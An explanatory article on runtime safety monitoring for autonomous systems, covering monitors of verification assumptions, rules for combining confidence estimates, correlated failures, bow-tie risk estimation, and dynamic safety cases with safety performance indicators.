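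The researchers modelled the vehicle and its surroundings and used a tool called Verisig to compute which states the model could reach. They verified that the vehicle would neither lose the pipeline nor hit an obstacle. However, the network that reads the side sonar was too complex to include in the model, so they assumed that its estimates were accurate to within a fixed error. They made other assumptions to simplify the model too, and analysed six in all. The table shows when each one matters. The monitor readings in the last column are invented.

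| Assumption | Obstacle detected | No obstacle detected | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the vehicle's true state is one of the starting states the proof covers | needed | needed | 0.98 |
| A2: the vehicle moves as the model predicts | needed | needed | 0.97 |
| A3: the error in the obstacle's distance is within its bound | needed | – | 0.90 |
| A4: the errors in the pipeline's distance and direction are within their bounds | needed | needed | 0.95 |
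| A5: the detector has not missed an obstacle | – | needed | 0.80 |
| A6: the detector has not reported an obstacle that isn't there | needed | – | 0.92 |

If the detector reports an obstacle, it can't also have missed it, so A5 drops out. If it reports nothing, there is no false report to worry about and no obstacle distance for the controller to use, so A6 and A3 drop out. (The paper's printed formula swaps A5 and A6, but its explanation has them this way round.)

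Multiplying all six readings gives 0.60, but multiplying only those for the relevant assumptions gives 0.75 when the detector reports an obstacle and 0.72 when it doesn't. The software doesn't need to estimate which case applies because it has the detector's output.

A5 is hard to monitor because it matters only when the sonar image seems to show open water, and the monitor has to use much the same image to judge whether something is hidden there.

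### From a proof to a number

The method has three steps:

1. Engineers verify the system under stated assumptions and work out which combinations of them are enough for safety. This resembles a hazard analysis, except that it starts from the limits of the proof instead of from broken parts.
2. They build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it against cases in which they know whether the assumption held.
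3. They combine the monitors' outputs according to the logic of the first step.

The monitors have to output probabilities because most assumptions involve quantities that the vehicle can't observe. A3, for example, requires the estimated distance to an obstacle to be within a set amount of the true distance, but the vehicle only has the estimate. For A2, Ruchkin and colleagues planned to compare the vehicle's responses to steering commands with the model's predictions. For perception, they planned to correct the neural network's own confidence estimates.

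*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* presents the full method and gives several rules for the third step. Suppose that safety requires two assumptions, whose monitors output 0.9 and 0.8.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Weighted average, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 | 0.85 |
| Power product, both exponents 2 | 0.9² × 0.8² | 0.52 |
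| Logistic regression | sigmoid(−6 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8) | 0.69 |
| Sequential Bayes | odds of 1.5 × 2 × 1.2 = 3.6 | 0.78 |

The product is correct if the two assumptions hold or fail independently. Engineers can make the power product more cautious by raising its exponents. Logistic regression learns its weights (here −6, 4 and 4) from past runs.

Sequential Bayes updates the probability that the assumptions hold using one monitor at a time. In this example, both assumptions held in 60% of past cases, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A reading of 0.9 from one monitor was twice as common when both held as when at least one failed, and a reading of 0.8 from the other was 1.2 times as common. Multiplying the starting odds by 2 and then by 1.2 gives odds of 3.6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.78 that both assumptions hold.

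Two assumptions can't both hold more often than the less likely one does. If the readings are right, the probability that both hold is therefore at most 0.8, and the average of 0.85 is too high. Averaging makes more sense when two monitors watch the same assumption. The learned rules can correct for flaws in the monitors, but unlike the plain product, they need data from runs in which someone recorded whether both assumptions held.

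### From assumptions to safety

A monitor of assumptions is useful only if its output also relates to safety. Write *m* for the combined output, *A* for the event that all the relevant assumptions hold and *S* for the event that the vehicle stays safe. Then

$$\Pr(S \mid m) = \Pr(A \mid m)\,\Pr(S \mid A, m) + \Pr(\text{not } A \mid m)\,\Pr(S \mid \text{not } A, m)$$

Suppose the monitor outputs 0.80 but the assumptions hold in only 70% of such cases, so it overstates their probability by 0.10. If the proof is right about the real vehicle, the vehicle is safe in all of those 70%, and it may also be safe in some of the other 30%. The probability of safety is therefore at least 0.70, and the output overstates it by at most 0.10, whatever happens when the assumptions fail. This is why the bound on overconfidence needs such weak conditions.

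A bound on the error in both directions has to cover the other 30% as well. If half of those cases end safely, the true probability of safety is 85% and the output is 0.05 too low. If they all end safely, it is 0.20 too low. Ruchkin and colleagues showed that the expected calibration error for safety is at most a sum of three errors:

$$ECE_{\text{safety}} \le e_{\text{model}} + e_{\text{assumption}} + e_{\text{monitor}}$$

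In a simplified version of the argument, the model error is the probability that the vehicle comes to harm even though every assumption holds, which can happen if the verified model leaves something out. The assumption error is the probability that the assumptions fail but the vehicle stays safe. The monitor error is the calibration error for the assumptions. The first two errors cover the cases where the vehicle is safe or the assumptions hold, but not both, so together they limit how far the probability of safety can differ from the probability that the assumptions hold.

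The assumption error can make this bound nearly useless. If a cautious vehicle spends 30% of its time operating safely outside its assumptions, the bound is at least 0.30 even with a perfect monitor. The overconfidence bound isn't affected by this, but it does depend on the model. If 2% of the cases in which all assumptions hold end in harm, the guaranteed 70% in the example drops to 68.6%.

### Two case studies

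Ruchkin and colleagues tried the method on the underwater vehicle and the mountain car, each with two monitors. The mountain car is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The table gives the expected calibration error of each output as a predictor of actual safety.

| System | One monitor alone | The other alone | Product |
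|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0.285 | 0.241 | 0.129 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.111 | 0.239 | 0.107 |

On the mountain car, multiplying the two monitors' outputs cut the error to about half that of the better monitor, as one would hope when both assumptions matter and neither monitor can detect violations of the other's assumption. On the underwater vehicle, the product beat the better monitor by only 0.004, which is too small a difference to draw conclusions from.

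Even the improved errors are large for a safety estimate. With an average error above 0.1, the true probability behind an output of 0.95 could easily be 0.85, which is three times the risk. The case studies are better evidence that combining monitors can help than that the combined number is accurate enough to act on.

They also involve only two assumptions, while the pipeline inspector needs four or five at a time. As of mid-2026, no title in Ruchkin's publication list, *Conference Papers*, mentioned extending the theorems to dependent monitors or to more than two.

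### When murky water breaks several assumptions at once

The theory for combining monitors requires that whether one assumption holds does not depend on whether another does, and that a monitor's reading carries no information about the assumptions it does not monitor. Ruchkin and colleagues recognised from the start that these conditions can fail. If murky water blurs the sonar image, for example, the obstacle detector may miss obstacles, report false ones and get distances wrong, all at the same time. They therefore proposed monitoring all assumptions about one component together, and suggested that different components are often independent.

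This doesn't fully solve the problem, since murky water can affect both the front and side sonars. Separate components can also be linked through the vehicle's motion. In the Donkey Car experiments, steering faults soon led to unfamiliar camera images. Mao and colleagues also computed an anomaly score from the steering signals and a world model's forecasts, but it added little to calibration because the score from the camera images already captured most of these faults. Monitors of A2 and A4 could overlap in the same way.

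How much it matters that assumptions tend to fail together depends on whether safety needs all of them or only one. Suppose the water is murky 10% of the time, and two perception assumptions each hold 98% of the time in clear water and 30% in murky water. Each then holds 91% of the time overall. Multiplying gives an 83% chance that both hold, but the true figure is 87% because their failures tend to coincide. If safety needs both, multiplying therefore underestimates safety, which is a less dangerous error than overestimating it.

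Suppose the two assumptions concern two separate sonars, and either one working is enough. Multiplying the failure probabilities gives a 0.8% chance that both fail, but the true figure is 4.9%, six times as high. Multiplying therefore underestimates the risk, and this problem applies to every argument that a backup makes a system safe. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how it can happen in cars that combine cameras, radar and laser sensors. If the software has the wrong position for a sensor, the combined picture of the road is shifted, while each sensor still appears healthy.

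*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two AI agents failed together across 18,000 missions in which one handed work to the other. When both agents used the same language model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly.

When safety needs all the assumptions, engineers can avoid the independence condition altogether. In the worst case, failures never coincide, so their probabilities add up. With *n* assumptions that hold with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

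$$\Pr(\text{all hold}) \ge p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n - (n - 1)$$

or zero, if the right-hand side is negative. The table compares this floor with the product for five assumptions, the number that the pipeline inspector needs near an obstacle.

| Probability of each | Product | Floor without independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.590 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.328 | 0 |

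When confidence in each assumption is high, the lower bound on the probability that they all hold is only slightly below the estimate that assumes independence, so there is little reason to rely on independence. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the bound is zero, and therefore uninformative, whenever the average confidence falls below 1 − 1/*n* for *n* assumptions, but a vehicle with five assumptions at 0.80 should be switching to a fallback anyway.

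The floor does require each reading to be right at that moment, and calibrating each monitor separately doesn't ensure this. Take 100,000 moments, 1,000 of them in murky water. In the murk, the monitors for A3 and A4 always output 0.90, although each assumption holds only 30% of the time. In clear water, each outputs 0.90 in a random tenth of moments, and its assumption then holds 96% of the time. Over all the moments when one monitor outputs 0.90, its assumption holds 90% of the time, so it passes a calibration test. When both output 0.90 together, the picture is different:

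| Water | Both monitors output 0.90 | Both assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 990 | 912 |
| Murky | 1,000 | 90 |
| Total | 1,990 | 1,002 |

When both monitors output 0.90, the product is 0.81, which is above the floor of 0.80, but both assumptions hold only about half the time. The monitors rarely output 0.90 together in clear water, so when they do, there is an even chance that the vehicle is in murky water. Each monitor is well calibrated, but their combined estimate is too high by 0.3. To detect this error, engineers would have to test the combined output on data that includes enough murky water.

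One response is to model the dependence. Ruchkin and colleagues suggested several tools for this, including copulas, functions that combine separate probability distributions into a joint one. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses a copula to relate two distributions when estimating the risk from perception failures. But Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that if the copula has the wrong shape, a lower bound on reliability computed from it becomes less trustworthy as data accumulates, because the extra data narrows the estimate around the wrong value.

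One approach is to measure how often components succeed together and compute the lowest overall reliability consistent with those measurements. In a chain of four stages, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised this guaranteed minimum from 0.25 to 0.41. The same calculation should work for assumptions about a vehicle if test runs record which assumptions held at the same time. The result would apply only to the test conditions, so murky conditions would need their own measurements.

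### Fewer separate assumptions

Instead of combining monitors, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues later did the computationally demanding work before deployment and stored the results, in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023). They divide the system's possible states into small boxes and use simulations to estimate how large its perception errors are. A model checker, a program that works through a model's possible behaviours, then computes the lowest probability of staying safe from each box over a fixed number of steps. During operation, the software only has to estimate which box the system is in and look up the stored probability.

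For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that the pipeline inspector is 10 m from an obstacle and a 20% chance that it is only 4 m away, and that the stored probabilities of safety at those distances are 0.99 and 0.60. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60, or about 0.91. Looking up only the average distance of 8.8 m would probably give a higher estimate, because it does not account for the possibility that the obstacle is close.

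This design doesn't multiply the outputs of separate assumption monitors, because a single distribution over states can represent errors that occur together. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the estimates are conservative if the model is conservative and the state estimates are calibrated, and a case study on simulated water tanks supported this result. But murky water would still make the perception errors differ from those the engineers measured in simulation, and it could make the state estimates poorly calibrated.

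Another approach is to test the model's predictions continuously. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) uses the verified model to predict the probabilities of the system's possible next states, then scores the prediction once the next state occurs. The monitor outputs a range for the average score so far, and with a chosen probability that range is correct at every moment of the run. This guarantee holds even if the environment changes, because the method makes almost no assumptions about it. For the same reason, the guarantee covers only past predictions, so a model that predicted well in clear water may still fail when the water turns murky.

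Henzinger and colleagues also allow engineers to give more weight to the predictions that matter most for the proof and to compare a new model with a trusted one. The comparison often reached a decision after a few hundred observations.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests the central step of a proof instead of the whole model. Supermartingale certificates are functions of the system's state whose expected value must fall by a set amount at each step. In one example, a robot climbs towards a target, and each step moves it 0.01 forwards or, if it slips, 0.01 backwards. The proof that it will arrive relies on a slip probability of 1/4, which brings it 0.005 closer per step on average. A steeper slope or a wet one would break that condition, and the monitor doesn't need to distinguish the two causes.

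The monitor works like a gambler who starts with a balance of 1 and bets an eighth of it at fair odds that the robot's next step will be a slip. A slip multiplies the balance by 1.375, and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the slip probability is 1/4, the average factor is exactly 1, so the balance does not grow on average. An alarm set to go off when the balance reaches 20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long the robot runs. If the robot starts slipping on half its steps, the balance typically grows by about 10% per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

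*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the same idea to proofs that use a learned function to show that a system avoids unsafe states.

Such balances are also easy to combine when one cause affects several tests. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes how to do this under any kind of dependence, and *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends averaging them for monitoring during operation. If every balance has an expected value of at most 1, so does their average, even if murky water affects them all. Balances of 12 and 30 average 21, which is enough for an alarm at 20. Multiplying them to get 360 would be valid only under further conditions, such as independence. However, averaging can delay the alarm. If six tests run side by side and five balances have shrunk to almost nothing, the sixth has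 to reach about 120 to raise it.

This method's 5% guarantee covers false alarms, whereas the overconfidence bound of Ruchkin and colleagues covers the opposite mistake. The guarantee doesn't limit how long the monitor can take to detect a real violation, and a vehicle close to an obstacle may not have 32 steps to spare. The monitor also outputs an alarm, not a probability of safety. However, Giacobbe and colleagues found that betting strategies that favour recent observations and nearby states are better at detecting local problems, such as one steep stretch of the hill.

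A more basic limitation is that these tests only work if the system's true state can be observed. The climbing robot's position is known, but the pipeline inspector has to infer its position from sonar. If the water turns murky, the readings that should reveal a broken assumption are wrong, and they may still match the model. Betting tests therefore seem well suited to A2, where good sensors can measure a current pushing the vehicle off course, but poorly suited to A3 and A4.

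According to CPS-VO, an online hub for this field, a University of Florida project will develop separate anomaly scores for perception, motion and control and combine them into a calibrated confidence in safety, with formal guarantees. The project runs until June 2028.

All of this helps only with assumptions that somebody has written down. In *CAREER*, a research grant summary, Ruchkin argues that engineers struggle to understand and formalise the assumptions behind systems that learn from large amounts of data. Suppose the proof about the pipeline inspector assumes that obstacles stay still, but nobody has listed this assumption. A drifting fishing net could then catch the vehicle while all its monitors output values close to 1.

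## How can a hazard analysis give a running estimate of risk?

A hazard analysis lists what could lead to an accident and what should prevent it. Most safety cases already contain one, and if engineers add probabilities to it, they can use it instead of a proof to estimate risk while the system runs.

### The bow-tie diagram

The bow-tie diagram is a common way to draw a hazard analysis. The top event, the loss of control, is in the middle. *Creating BowTies*, a guide from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), describes this event as "undesirable but recoverable". Threats that can cause it are on the left and its consequences are on the right. The barriers between them either prevent the top event or help the system recover from it.

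Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, drew a bow-tie for an aircraft that taxis without a pilot and uses a camera to follow the runway's centreline. The top event is straying too far from the centreline, and the consequence is running off the side of the runway. Their example safety target is one overrun per million taxi operations. The table shows a simplified version of the bow-tie with invented numbers.

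| Threat | Probability per taxi operation | Prevention barrier | Probability that the barrier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller steers away from the centreline | 0.0001 | Backup controller | 0.02 |
| The centreline markings are obscured | 0.01 | Backup perception | 0.005 |

If emergency braking, the recovery barrier, fails 1% of the time, the probability of an overrun is

$$(0.0001 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.005) \times 0.01 = 5.2 \times 10^{-7}$$

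or about half the permitted risk. Now suppose that braking fails 5% of the time on a wet runway. The risk rises to 2.6 per million, well above the target, although nothing on the aircraft has broken. Denney and Pai use accumulated operating data to reassess the risk and check it against the approved level, but a runway can get wet in minutes.

### Barriers that depend on the conditions

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes software that recalculates a bow-tie during operation. A function for each barrier gives the barrier's probability of success in the current state, which consists of the component failures present, the environmental conditions and the outputs of the run-time monitors. The frequency of each threat can also depend on the state.

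The main example is a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is a neural network that steers and sets the speed using cameras, and should slow down in time. If it doesn't, the car approaches the obstruction too fast, which is the top event. The last barrier is an emergency brake that uses radar. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of pedestrians and vehicles encountered per minute, *c* is the network's probability of success and *b* the brake's, the collision rate in state *s* is

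$$\lambda(s) = \big[f_1(s) + f_2(s)\big]\,\big[1 - c(s)\big]\,\big[1 - b(s)\big]$$

and the probability of at least one collision within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), if conditions stay the same.

The brake's success depends on the radar and the rain, because rain makes the simulated radar noisier. With rain on a scale from 0 to 1, the probabilities are:

| Condition | Brake succeeds |
|---|---|
| Rain up to 0.2 | 0.833 |
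| Rain 0.2–0.4 | 0.700 |
| Rain 0.4–0.6 | 0.714 |
| Rain 0.6–0.8 | 0.042 |
| Rain above 0.8 | 0.056 |
| Radar failed | 0 |

The network's success depends on the images. Six detectors check three cameras for blur and blockage, and a monitor outputs a number *m* that rises when images look unlike the training data. Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, give the formula. Apart from a constant for the sensors, which the example below sets to 1, it is

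$$c(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.049(m - 5.754)}} \times \prod_{d=1}^{6} \frac{p_d}{0.4}$$

Here *p_d* is the network's success rate given what detector *d* currently shows, and 0.4 appears to be its overall success rate. For the centre camera, *p_d* is 0.351 with blur and 0.417 without. (The published diagram doesn't label the two columns, but only this reading makes faults harmful.)

Suppose the car meets one pedestrian and one vehicle per minute, in light rain with clean cameras and *m* = 0. The first factor is 0.57 and the six ratios multiply to 1.27, so the network succeeds 72% of the time. The rain then increases to 0.7, water blurs the centre camera and *m* rises to 20. The update goes as follows:

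1. Blur lowers the product of the six ratios to 1.07, and the higher *m* lowers the first factor to 0.33. The network now succeeds only 35% of the time.
2. With two threats per minute, the top event occurs 2 × 0.646 = 1.29 times per minute.
3. The brake fails 95.8% of the time in this rain, so the collision rate is 1.29 × 0.958 = 1.24 per minute.
4. The probability of a collision within a minute is 1 − e^(−1.24), or 71%.

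| Conditions | Network fails | Brake fails | Collisions per minute | Probability within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain, clean cameras, *m* = 0 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.09 | 9% |
| Light rain, blurred centre camera, *m* = 0 | 0.392 | 0.167 | 0.13 | 12% |
| Heavy rain, clean cameras, *m* = 0 | 0.278 | 0.958 | 0.53 | 41% |
| Heavy rain, blurred centre camera, *m* = 20 | 0.646 | 0.958 | 1.24 | 71% |

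Most of the increase comes from the brake. The blurred camera adds only three percentage points on its own.

Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities assumes that the barriers fail independently. The same assumption was a problem for monitors of proof assumptions in murky water. Including rain in the state helps because each barrier's probability can then depend on it. But the network's formula has no term for rain, and Hartsell and colleagues trained the unfamiliarity monitor on clear and rainy scenes. If rain impairs the network without blurring a camera, the estimate may barely change.

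When the software can't determine the state, it averages over the possible ones. For instance, if the rain is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, the brake's probability of failure is the average of 0.286 and 0.958, or 0.62.

### Estimated and actual collisions

Hartsell and colleagues compared the estimates with collisions in 608 simulated runs. They varied cloud, rain and standing water at random, and also brightened, blurred or partly blocked the camera images. The car had an average of 0.829 collisions per minute, or one every 72 seconds. For six scenes of increasing difficulty, with 20 runs each, the results were:

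| Scene | Estimated collisions per minute | Observed collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.67 |

The estimates clearly separate the safer scenes from the more dangerous ones. They also fitted the outcomes better than a fixed rate of 0.829 for every run, by 30.9 units of log-likelihood. This is very strong evidence that conditions matter, but averaged over the 608 runs, the estimates gave each outcome only about 5% more probability than the fixed rate did. The fixed rate had an unfair advantage, since the researchers calculated it from the same collisions.

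The paper notes that the software overestimates the risk when its estimate is above one collision per minute. The paper's trend lines also imply that the software underestimates low risks, which is more worrying because a car would keep driving when the estimate is low. At an estimate of 0.2 collisions per minute, the line fitted to the lower-risk runs predicts 0.33.

The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it depends on lengthened each control cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds on a desktop computer with four graphics cards. The researchers also smoothed the risk estimates by averaging the last 20, which would cover more than four seconds of driving at 0.217 seconds per cycle.

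The method was also tested on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. An obstacle closer than 30 m is the threat, and one closer than 5 m is the top event. The probability estimates came from 350 simulations with obstacles of different sizes and various thruster faults. In one run, a thruster dropped to 60% efficiency after 45 seconds, and the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle then redistributed the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. This shows that the estimate responds to faults and repairs, but it had not yet been compared with actual collisions.

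### Estimating where a taxiing aircraft is

ReSonAte estimates an average risk for the current conditions, so its result in the car example is the same whether the road ahead is empty or a child is crossing it. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, instead estimate where one aircraft is and where it is going. Their assurance measure is the probability that a stated property of the system holds. For an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway, the property is that its nose wheel is within 2 m of the centreline.

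A neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. Because the network can be wrong, a second model estimates the true offset. This is a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities affect one another over time. It divides the runway's width into nine intervals, seven of them within the 2 m limit, and assigns a probability to each. It works in four steps:

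1. It predicts the aircraft's current position from the previous probabilities and the neural network's previous estimates of offset and heading.
2. It adds evidence from the latest image, using 280 decision trees trained on images with known positions. If a detector flags the image as unusual, the image counts for less.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the seven intervals within the limit. The total is the assurance measure.
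4. It predicts the position for six more steps of 0.33 seconds, without new images. The researchers chose this period of about two seconds based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m limit.

Suppose the prediction in the first step gives a 90% probability that the aircraft is within the limit, or odds of 9 to 1. If the new image is four times as likely when the aircraft is outside the limit as when it is within it, the odds fall to 9 to 4, and the assurance measure falls to 69%.

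Asaadi and colleagues treat the safety property as false once the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline reaches 30%. It can be this high because straying is only the top event in the bow-tie, and the aircraft may still recover. The engineers chose the threshold by judgement, to prevent overruns without stopping the aircraft too often. The software then uses a simple model of how likely an overrun is to turn the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

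They tested the model in a flight simulator with two versions of the neural network. The table compares the Bayesian model with a simple check of whether the neural network's own estimate was within 2 m.

| Test conditions | Violations detected, neural network | Violations detected, Bayesian model | Safe positions recognised, neural network | Safe positions recognised, Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
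| First version, clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| First version, clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| First version, overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Second version, overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Second version, clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

The fourth row gives the strongest support for using a separate model. The neural network's own estimates revealed almost none of the violations. The Bayesian model detected nearly all of them, but it also rejected a fifth of the safe positions. Both depend on the same camera, so a fault that produces plausible but wrong images could cause errors in both.

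These tests cover only the yes-or-no verdict. They don't show whether the aircraft is within the limit 95% of the time when the assurance measure is 0.95. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that their validation was not exhaustive and that they had trouble getting enough useful data.

### Conditions that nobody simulated

Both methods get their probabilities mostly from simulation. Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 scenarios in which another vehicle was the only threat, to measure how well the car's neural network handles other vehicles. Six yes-or-no detectors can produce 64 combinations of results, which would leave fewer than five runs for each on average, so they estimated the effect of each detector's result separately and multiplied the effects. This requires less data, but it could miss faults that are dangerous only in combination, such as blur on all three cameras.

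For each condition, they used Laplace's rule of succession. If a barrier failed *k* times in *n* trials, its estimated probability of success is

$$1 - \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The rule prevents a handful of trials from producing a probability of exactly 0 or 1. It may also explain why the brake's figure is slightly better in the heaviest rain (0.056) than in rain of 0.6 to 0.8 (0.042). The rule gives 0.042 after 22 failures in 22 trials and 0.056 after 16 failures in 16. If those were the counts, the brake failed every trial in both conditions, and its figure is higher in the heaviest rain only because there were fewer trials.

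With no trials, the rule gives 0.5, which is far off for both a brake that doesn't work in heavy rain and one that works 999 times in 1,000. A condition missing from the state is worse, because the estimate doesn't change with it. On a dry, frosty morning the rain reading is zero, so the brake's estimated chance of success stays at 0.833 even if the road is covered in ice.

The taxiing aircraft's model has a similar weakness. Asaadi and colleagues designed its position predictions to spread the probability evenly over all nine intervals when the readings are unlike the data used to build it. Seven of the nine are within the limit of 2 m from the centreline, so equal probabilities give a 78% chance that the aircraft is within the limit. The remaining 22% is below the 30% threshold, so without further evidence from the image, the aircraft would keep taxiing even though the predictions contain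 no information about where it is. If the probability were spread evenly over the width of a 30 m runway instead, the chance of being within the limit would be only 13%.

One response is to search for dangerous conditions before deployment. Ramakrishna and colleagues tested two guided methods, which use earlier simulation results to choose the next scene, against three conventional ones over 250 scenes each. The guided methods found high-risk conditions in 83% and 92% of their scenes, compared with 56% to 71% for the conventional ones. The guided method that reached 92% took 897 minutes, while the other took 332.

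The search is partly circular, though, because a scene counts as high-risk when ReSonAte's own estimate plus a penalty for actual driving violations exceeds a threshold. The penalty can reveal dangers that the estimate misses, but the estimate steers the search towards dangers already in the bow-tie. Even high-risk scenes had few actual violations, which the researchers attribute to a well-trained neural network and a good emergency brake. ReSonAte could also have overestimated the risk.

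After the researchers retrained the neural network with 50 of the high-risk scenes from the search, the number of test scenes with violations fell from 11 to 6 out of 80. But the retrained network is a different barrier, so they would need to measure its success probabilities again.

Another improvement is to report how uncertain the estimate is. A success probability of 0.5 might be assumed before any trials, or it might be measured from 1,000 successes in 2,000 trials. Hartsell and colleagues left confidence bounds for future work. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) turns a hazard analysis and fault trees into a Bayesian network that outputs expected performance and its variance. The paper's example is the object detector in a self-parking car.

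Bayesian networks can also represent factors that a system can't measure directly. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) uses a bow-tie-shaped network to estimate a ship's risk of collision and grounding at each position its route planner considers. The estimate still depends on which measurements the network receives. In *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (2026), the network includes equipment reliability and weather, but for simplicity the researchers supplied only five inputs, such as water depth and distance to shore. With those inputs, a failing engine wouldn't change the estimated risk until the ship was drifting towards a hazard.

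## How is a safety case connected to data from operation?

Most of the probabilities in a hazard analysis come from simulations and tests. Data from operation can show whether those probabilities were right, but only if engineers have decided in advance which records are relevant to each part of the safety case and what they will do if the records contradict it.

### A safety case that changes

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015) proposed the dynamic safety case, which aims to keep computing confidence in a system's safety while it operates, and to revise the reasoning before anyone gets hurt. Habli's slides based on the paper, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, point out that a safety argument depends on a particular design, environment and list of hazards, and on estimates of how well each hazard is controlled. All of these can change,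 and often do. The slides show pages from a Boeing 757 pilots' handbook, first as printed and then with the pilots' own annotations, so an assessment of only the printed pages may cover a procedure that the crew no longer follows.

Habli lists four attributes of a dynamic safety case:

- Continuity: safety is a matter of operation, so assurance doesn't stop at approval.
- Proactivity: engineers look for precursors of dangerous behaviour as well as faults and failures.
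- Computability: software can assess current confidence from operating data, which requires much automation and formality.
- Updatability: the argument may be incomplete because the system is still changing, but it has to be well formed, with the open tasks marked.

The work runs in a cycle of four steps. For the shuttle between the station and the hospital, one round might go like this:

1. Identify. Engineers look for doubts in the safety case and link each to something they can measure. One doubt is whether the detector finds real pedestrians at 40 m as reliably as it found the dummy.
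2. Monitor. They record how far away each pedestrian was when the detector first found them, leaving out people who stepped from behind an obstacle.
3. Analyse. The track trials had 4 late detections in 2,000, or 0.2%. The first winter brings 30 in 5,000, or 0.6%. At the trial rate there would have been about 10, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and confidence in the claim about the detector should fall.
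4. Respond. They can retrain the detector, restrict the shuttle or revise the argument. The shuttle needs only 12 m to stop, so if every late detection still came at 30 m or more, it may be enough to claim a range of 30 m.

Software can automate parts of the response. In one of Habli's example rules, when traffic density exceeds a limit, the software removes every branch of the argument that relies on density staying below that limit. In another, when confidence in a claim drops below a threshold, it creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence. Removing a branch only records that a claim has lost its support. Neither rule slows the vehicle down, so the vehicle also needs a fallback while the claim is unsupported.

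### Safety performance indicators

The monitoring step requires agreed measurements. Aviation has long used safety performance indicators for this. UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, is built around the safety case and applies these indicators to self-driving vehicles. The latest edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

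UL 4600 defines safety performance indicators (SPIs) broadly, as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, found that people were using the term for almost anything they measured, so they narrowed it. They define an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. A measure of how smoothly the vehicle corners is an SPI only if a claim depends on it. Similarly, a 1% miss rate on one camera isn't an SPI until somebody has worked out how many misses the rest of the vehicle can tolerate.

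Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions in service. Leading indicators measure things that tend to come before harm, such as how often a single sensor fails to detect a pedestrian. Another leading indicator, from slides by Koopman (2021), is how often a vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian. A shuttle may run for years without an injury, so its engineers would learn very little from a lagging indicator, but they can count late detections of pedestrians every week. However, a leading indicator is only as good as the engineers' theory of how the events it counts lead to injuries.

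Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics* (2020) goes through several kinds of indicator in the standard:

| What it measures | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety of the whole vehicle | Collisions (lagging); near misses and broken traffic rules (leading) |
| Faults that occur more often than assumed | The design allows for one corrupted network packet in a million, but one in ten is corrupted |
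| Surprises | The classification of an object in the road keeps flickering |
| Recovery from failures | A fallback that should work 99% of the time works 90% of the time |

Faults are easier to overlook when a backup hides them. Koopman imagines a car with two computers, one of which crashes every ten minutes instead of once a year. Nobody in the car notices, because the other computer keeps working. Suppose the computers crash independently and take a minute to restart. If each crashed once a year, both would be down at the same time about once in 260,000 years of continuous running. If one crashed every ten minutes, that would happen about once in five years.

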